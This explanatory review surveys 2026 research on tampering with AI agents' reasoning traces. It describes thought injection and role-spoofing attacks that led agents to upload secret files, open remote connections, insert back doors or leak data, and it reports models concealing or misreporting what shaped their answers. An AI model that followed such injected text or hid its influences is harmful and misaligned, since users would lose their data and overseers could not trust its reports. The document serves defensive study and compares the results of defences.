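An observer can compare an agent's runs by their actions and their reasoning, which may not diverge at the same time. In *AgentDiff*, Zhang and Guo (2026) made small changes to questions without changing the correct answer. Some changed the wording, through paraphrases or synonyms, and others changed the presentation, through reordering, new formatting or an irrelevant sentence. They tested ten models on maths problems and questions that combine several facts.

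Across 68 combinations of model, questions and prompting format, changes in wording altered the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than similarly sized changes in presentation. The gap appeared in 64 of the combinations, but its size is uncertain. When a different model rechecked a sample of the judgements about whether answers matched, the gap appeared in only 20 of 36 combinations.

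Zhang and Guo then examined the reasoning of an eleventh model in 1,800 runs. They report that changes in wording did not change the first action, but that from the second step onwards the reasoning drifted further from the original than it did after changes in presentation. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity to the original was 0.06 lower at the second step and 0.09 lower at the third and fourth. They call this "stealth divergence" and warn that someone who monitors only actions could miss it.

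For this model, however, the rates at which the two kinds of change altered the final answer differed by only about one percentage point. The drift in its reasoning therefore seems to have had little effect on the result. An observer who treats every difference in a trace as a sign of interference would raise many false alarms.

The figures also compare the two kinds of change only with each other, not with repeated runs of the unchanged question. They support the claim that wording matters more than presentation, but they don't show how much of the drift would have occurred without any change. To measure that, an experimenter would have to run the original question several times and compare the traces.

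## Outside text that passes for the model's own reasoning

An attacker who can't edit an agent's trace may still influence its reasoning by planting text that sounds like the model's own, a technique called thought injection. Whether this works depends on how the model distinguishes text it generated from other text.

### Who can write to a trace

Customers of commercial providers usually have less access to a trace than people who run an open-weight model themselves. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, note that the interfaces of leading closed models do not let customers write the start of the trace. Some providers also reject requests in which the customer has written part of the model's reply, though Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro found that others accept them.

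A trace may also be open to tampering as it passes from one component to another. The robot controller DeepThinkVLA writes a few sentences about what it needs to do, then generates movements from that text, the camera image and the instruction. Trinh, Azam and colleagues point out in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) that whoever controls the software between these two steps can replace the text.

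In simulated tabletop tasks where only language determined the goal, swapping the names of objects in the reasoning lowered the robot's success rate by 20.8 percentage points, although the instruction and the image were still correct. When the instruction was corrupted instead, supplying the reasoning that the model would have written for the correct one recovered 47.8 points, but the rate stayed 38 points below normal. Corrupted reasoning did less harm in tasks where the scene revealed more of the goal.

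Providers that encrypt traces may still return them to the customer, whose software sends them back with the next request. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) describes a weakness in this arrangement that could expose traces or let outsiders hide instructions in them. Researchers reported the weakness in August 2026, after notifying the providers.

Attackers can also insert text through the agent's memory, which may include notes on its earlier reasoning. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) consider an attacker who controls a plugin with permission to write to these notes. But the web pages and emails that an agent reads are still open to the most attackers.

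### How a model can tell who is speaking

A model reads everything as one stream of tokens, so the software marks each part with a role tag that identifies its source, such as the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Developers train models to give these sources different authority. A model should follow the user's requests, treat tool results only as information, and build on its own reasoning.

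In principle, a model can always identify the source of a passage. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) explains that modern systems separate messages with special tokens that only the software can add. If somebody types the same characters in a web page, the software breaks them into ordinary tokens. The model therefore only has to look back to the last special token and read the role name that follows it, which a two-layer network could do.

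But training does not force a model to learn this rule. In ordinary training conversations, text with a user tag reads as if a user wrote it, and tool results look like tool results. A model that relies on style, or on anything resembling a tag, therefore gets almost every training example right. It fails when someone deliberately makes these cues conflict with the actual tags.

### Evidence that style matters more than tags

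Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify roles mainly by style, so text that imitates a role gains that role's authority. They call this error role confusion.

To test this, they had a language model write false reasoning in favour of a harmful request, in the style of the model under attack, and added it to the request. Unlike UDora, this attack required no access to weights or probabilities and no repeated attempts. Without the false reasoning, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests. With it, the two open-weight models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the three versions of GPT-5 with 17% to 52%.

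The researchers also tried to make agents upload a secret file while summarising a web page. An ordinary injection worked in at most 2% of runs, except on the smallest model, where it worked in 26%. Adding false reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%.

The quality of the argument hardly affected the success rate, which was 60% for absurd justifications and 63% for plausible ones. Style mattered much more. When a language model rephrased the false reasoning to keep the argument but remove the target model's characteristic wording, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

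Ye and colleagues then put identical passages of web text inside each kind of role tag and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the models' internal values. Because the passages were the same for every tag, their style could not help the probe tell the tags apart.

The researchers applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. On average, it gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. This barely changed when they removed all the tags (83%) or put the whole conversation inside user tags (85%). In a larger test with four models, messages written by users still registered as 76% to 88% user text when they were tagged as tool results.

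The probe's results also predicted whether an attack would work. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. The surrounding text may have influenced the agent in other ways, so this correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than the rephrasing experiment. The probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

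### What happens when the attacker adds tags

Illendula and colleagues tested style and tags together on two open-weight models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. An agent had to summarise a business document that contained hidden text. In one task, the attacker wanted the agent to open a remote connection that would expose secrets on its machine, and in the other, to insert a back door into a software project.

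The hidden text imitated MiniMax's reasoning, GLM's reasoning or an ordinary user's request. The researchers tried each version with and without the thinking tags that surround a model's reasoning. They ran every condition 50 times and read each transcript to check whether the agent had completed the attacker's task.

| Model attacked | Style of hidden text | Remote connection, with tags | Remote connection, no tags | Back door, with tags | Back door, no tags |
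| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax's reasoning | 42% | 8% | 50% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | GLM's reasoning | 20% | 6% | 14% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM's reasoning | 16% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | MiniMax's reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Either | Ordinary user's request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The user-style version failed in all 400 runs, which agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that style matters. But the comparison does not fully isolate style, because the imitation reasoning came from traces that the models had written for the same tasks and so also contained a plan. MiniMax may have been more likely to follow a plan it had written itself.

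The tags also mattered. Without them, the attack on MiniMax in its own style was about a fifth as successful. This contradicts the broad claim that tags make no difference, but it doesn't show that real tags protect a model. The attacker supplied the thinking tags in this experiment as part of the hidden text. The real tag around the document marked it as a tool result, and MiniMax still carried out the attacker's task in up to half the runs. Ye and colleagues also found that a false label in plain text can make a command register as the user's, and a false thinking tag may work similarly.

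The effect of the tags varies by model. In a separate test, Illendula and colleagues gave three models a database of fictional customers and told them to protect it. They sent each model 1,000 requests containing false reasoning with tags and 1,000 without. Tags raised the share of runs that leaked data from 3.8% to 13.4% with GLM-5.3-Flash and from 9.8% to 13.5% with Qwen3.8-27B. With Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the rate was 10.6% with tags and 11.8% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

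Edelman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by asking models who had written particular messages. All the models they tested used both content and structure to decide, but in different proportions. They then wrote text that imitated a user in both content and structure, and compared how often each model did the tasks it requested with how often the model did the same tasks for a real user.

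| Model | Real user asked | Imitation in a tool result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |

For the first two models, the imitation had about as much authority as the user. Illendula and colleagues' user-style text had no false user tags, so its failure doesn't mean that imitating a user is harmless. However, Edelman and colleagues let the attacker insert any characters into the tool result, whereas some real tools filter characters.

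### Whether models notice

Napa and colleagues altered half of a set of traces and asked four large open-weight models which ones had been altered. When warned that changes were possible, the models did only slightly better than chance, and often no better. Without the warning, they did no better than chance.

The models were about as good at spotting changes in another model's trace as in their own. This suggests they were looking for odd reasoning and had no special familiarity with their own style. When told that a trace contained an irrelevant extra step, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases. They almost never located a missing or reworded step. Text that fits the surrounding argument is therefore likely to go unnoticed.

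Some closed models may do better. With the most helpful prompting, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 95% of insertions in Wang and colleagues' preference test, though warnings also led models to reject text they had written themselves. When asked just to continue an altered conversation, models almost never mentioned the change, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes did.

### Whether models acknowledge the influence

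A user might still learn about an injection by asking the model why it acted as it did. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, using 50 requests for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each request, the models nearly always included one particular item, for example Einstein among the scientists. The researchers inserted text into the model's real trace that gave either a plausible or an openly hateful reason to leave that item out. They then asked the model why the item was missing.

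| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, hateful reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Acknowledged, hateful reason | Acknowledged, plausible reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasons had a large effect, but the models rarely acknowledged the hateful ones. They usually gave an unrelated explanation, such as wanting to represent a range of scientific fields.

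The figures for plausible reasons are harder to interpret. Hao and colleagues say they asked the question after all 30,000 altered runs, which would include those where the model kept the item and had no influence to acknowledge. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have acknowledged a plausible reason in as many as 63% of the runs where it left the item out. The same correction raises its rate for hateful reasons only to about 7%. The researchers also counted an answer only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own, so the table leaves out vaguer admissions.

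Hao and colleagues describe the models as concealing the influence. In the smallest model, they found internal activity associated with flattery and, less strongly, with dishonesty. That is weak evidence of intent to conceal, because a model asked to explain a choice may simply produce the most presentable explanation.

Models that are misled about equally often can differ in how often their reasoning acknowledges the influence. *Towards Agentic Failure Analysis* reports an experiment in which misleading content in school maths problems turned right answers into wrong ones at similar rates for GPT-4o (1.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (1.2%). But GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned the content in only 13% of cases, compared with 75% for Claude.

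The wording of the question also matters. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, wrote the beginning of a harmful answer for ten open-weight models, let them finish it, and then asked whether they had meant to say it. When the inserted beginning had changed the models' behaviour, they claimed the answer as intended 25.3% of the time on average. When asked instead whether anyone had tampered with the answer, three Qwen models almost always said no, whether or not anyone had.

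In Illendula and colleagues' experiment, nobody asked the agent about the hidden text, so only a comment in its final response would have warned the user. MiniMax made no such comment in about 70% of runs with text in its own style and thinking tags. It stayed silent in only 2% of runs with user-style text and tags. Illendula and colleagues conclude that tags also make agents less likely to report an injection. The effect was clear for text in MiniMax's style, especially when GLM read it, but not for text in GLM's style. An agent can also stay silent when the attack fails. In the remote-connection task, GLM never mentioned text in its own style with tags, yet it carried out the task in only 16% of runs.

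### Filtering tags and style

Judging by the runs without tags, removing thinking tags from everything an agent reads would make the attack on MiniMax much less successful but would not stop it, and it would do little to protect Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

Removing the tags could also change where a leak appears. In the database test, Qwen3.8-27B revealed data only in its trace in about 18 runs with tags and 33 without, although it leaked less often overall without them. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the number fell from about 19 with tags to 11 without. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss all these leaks.

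*Nameless Tokenization* (2026) presents a defence for open-weight models that prevents outside text from reproducing a real role marker. The defence stopped forged messages, whereas an instruction to treat the text as data had stopped only plain injections. But Edelman and colleagues found that imitations made of ordinary tokens can also fool models, so protecting the real markers is not enough.

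Illendula and colleagues suggest screening documents for text that resembles the model's own reasoning, but did not test this. Ye and colleagues warn that a model trained to distrust such text may also distrust its real reasoning. A separate filter should avoid that problem, since it would check only outside text. It would still have to distinguish an attack from a harmless document that contains a model's reasoning, such as a research paper.

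### Training and internal probes

Developers can also train models to resist known attacks. Ye and colleagues argue that this mostly teaches models to recognise particular patterns, which attackers can avoid. In a small experimental model, Edelman and colleagues found that training against misleading content made the model more vulnerable to misleading structure. Qwen3.5-27B was also vulnerable to structural attacks after similar training.

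Training a model to report interference can also backfire. Nguyen and colleagues taught models to answer more accurately when asked whether they had meant a response. The improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering, and most models became more likely to complete a harmful answer that someone else had begun.

Edelman and colleagues propose using probes to detect when a model mistakes the source of a passage. The software knows each passage's true source, so it can compare that with the role the probe detects in the model's internal values and flag a mismatch, such as a tool result that registers as a user's message. They trained their probes on conversations made of random tokens, without examples of attacks. The probes separated clean conversations from ones with imitated roles almost perfectly, with fewer false alarms than earlier methods. However, the defence needs access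 to the model's internal values, so a company that uses a closed model through its provider can't add it on its own.

### Checking what the agent has done

Rahman and Kim's defence does not use the wording of a trace at all. In the attack they studied, an attacker puts forged notes in an agent's memory to make it appear that the agent has already completed a safety step, such as confirming a purchase with the user. The agent reads the notes and skips the step.

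SENTINEL, an earlier defence, scans the notes for suspicious phrases. It reduced the success of the original forgeries from 100% to 0%, but reworded notes succeeded equally often with or without it, in at least 98% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and in 44% on Llama 3.1 8B. Rahman and Kim conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable because they understand subtler hints, but three models from 2024 are too few to establish such a trend.

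Their own system keeps a separate log of the safety steps the agent has actually carried out. Only the trusted code that performs a step can add an entry, and each entry includes an authentication code computed with a secret key, so the system can detect tampering. When the agent tries to skip a step, the system looks for a matching entry for the same purchase or document. If it finds none, it carries out the step.

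No reworded forgery succeeded in 300 trials on each model, and the system never blocked a skip that the log supported. SENTINEL wrongly blocked 33% to 50% of legitimate operations. An agent that always repeated the safety step would be equally safe from these forgeries but would do unnecessary work.

The log protects only the decisions that developers have connected to it. It can show whether the agent confirmed a purchase, but it doesn't protect against forged reasoning that persuades the agent that a harmful purchase is a good idea.
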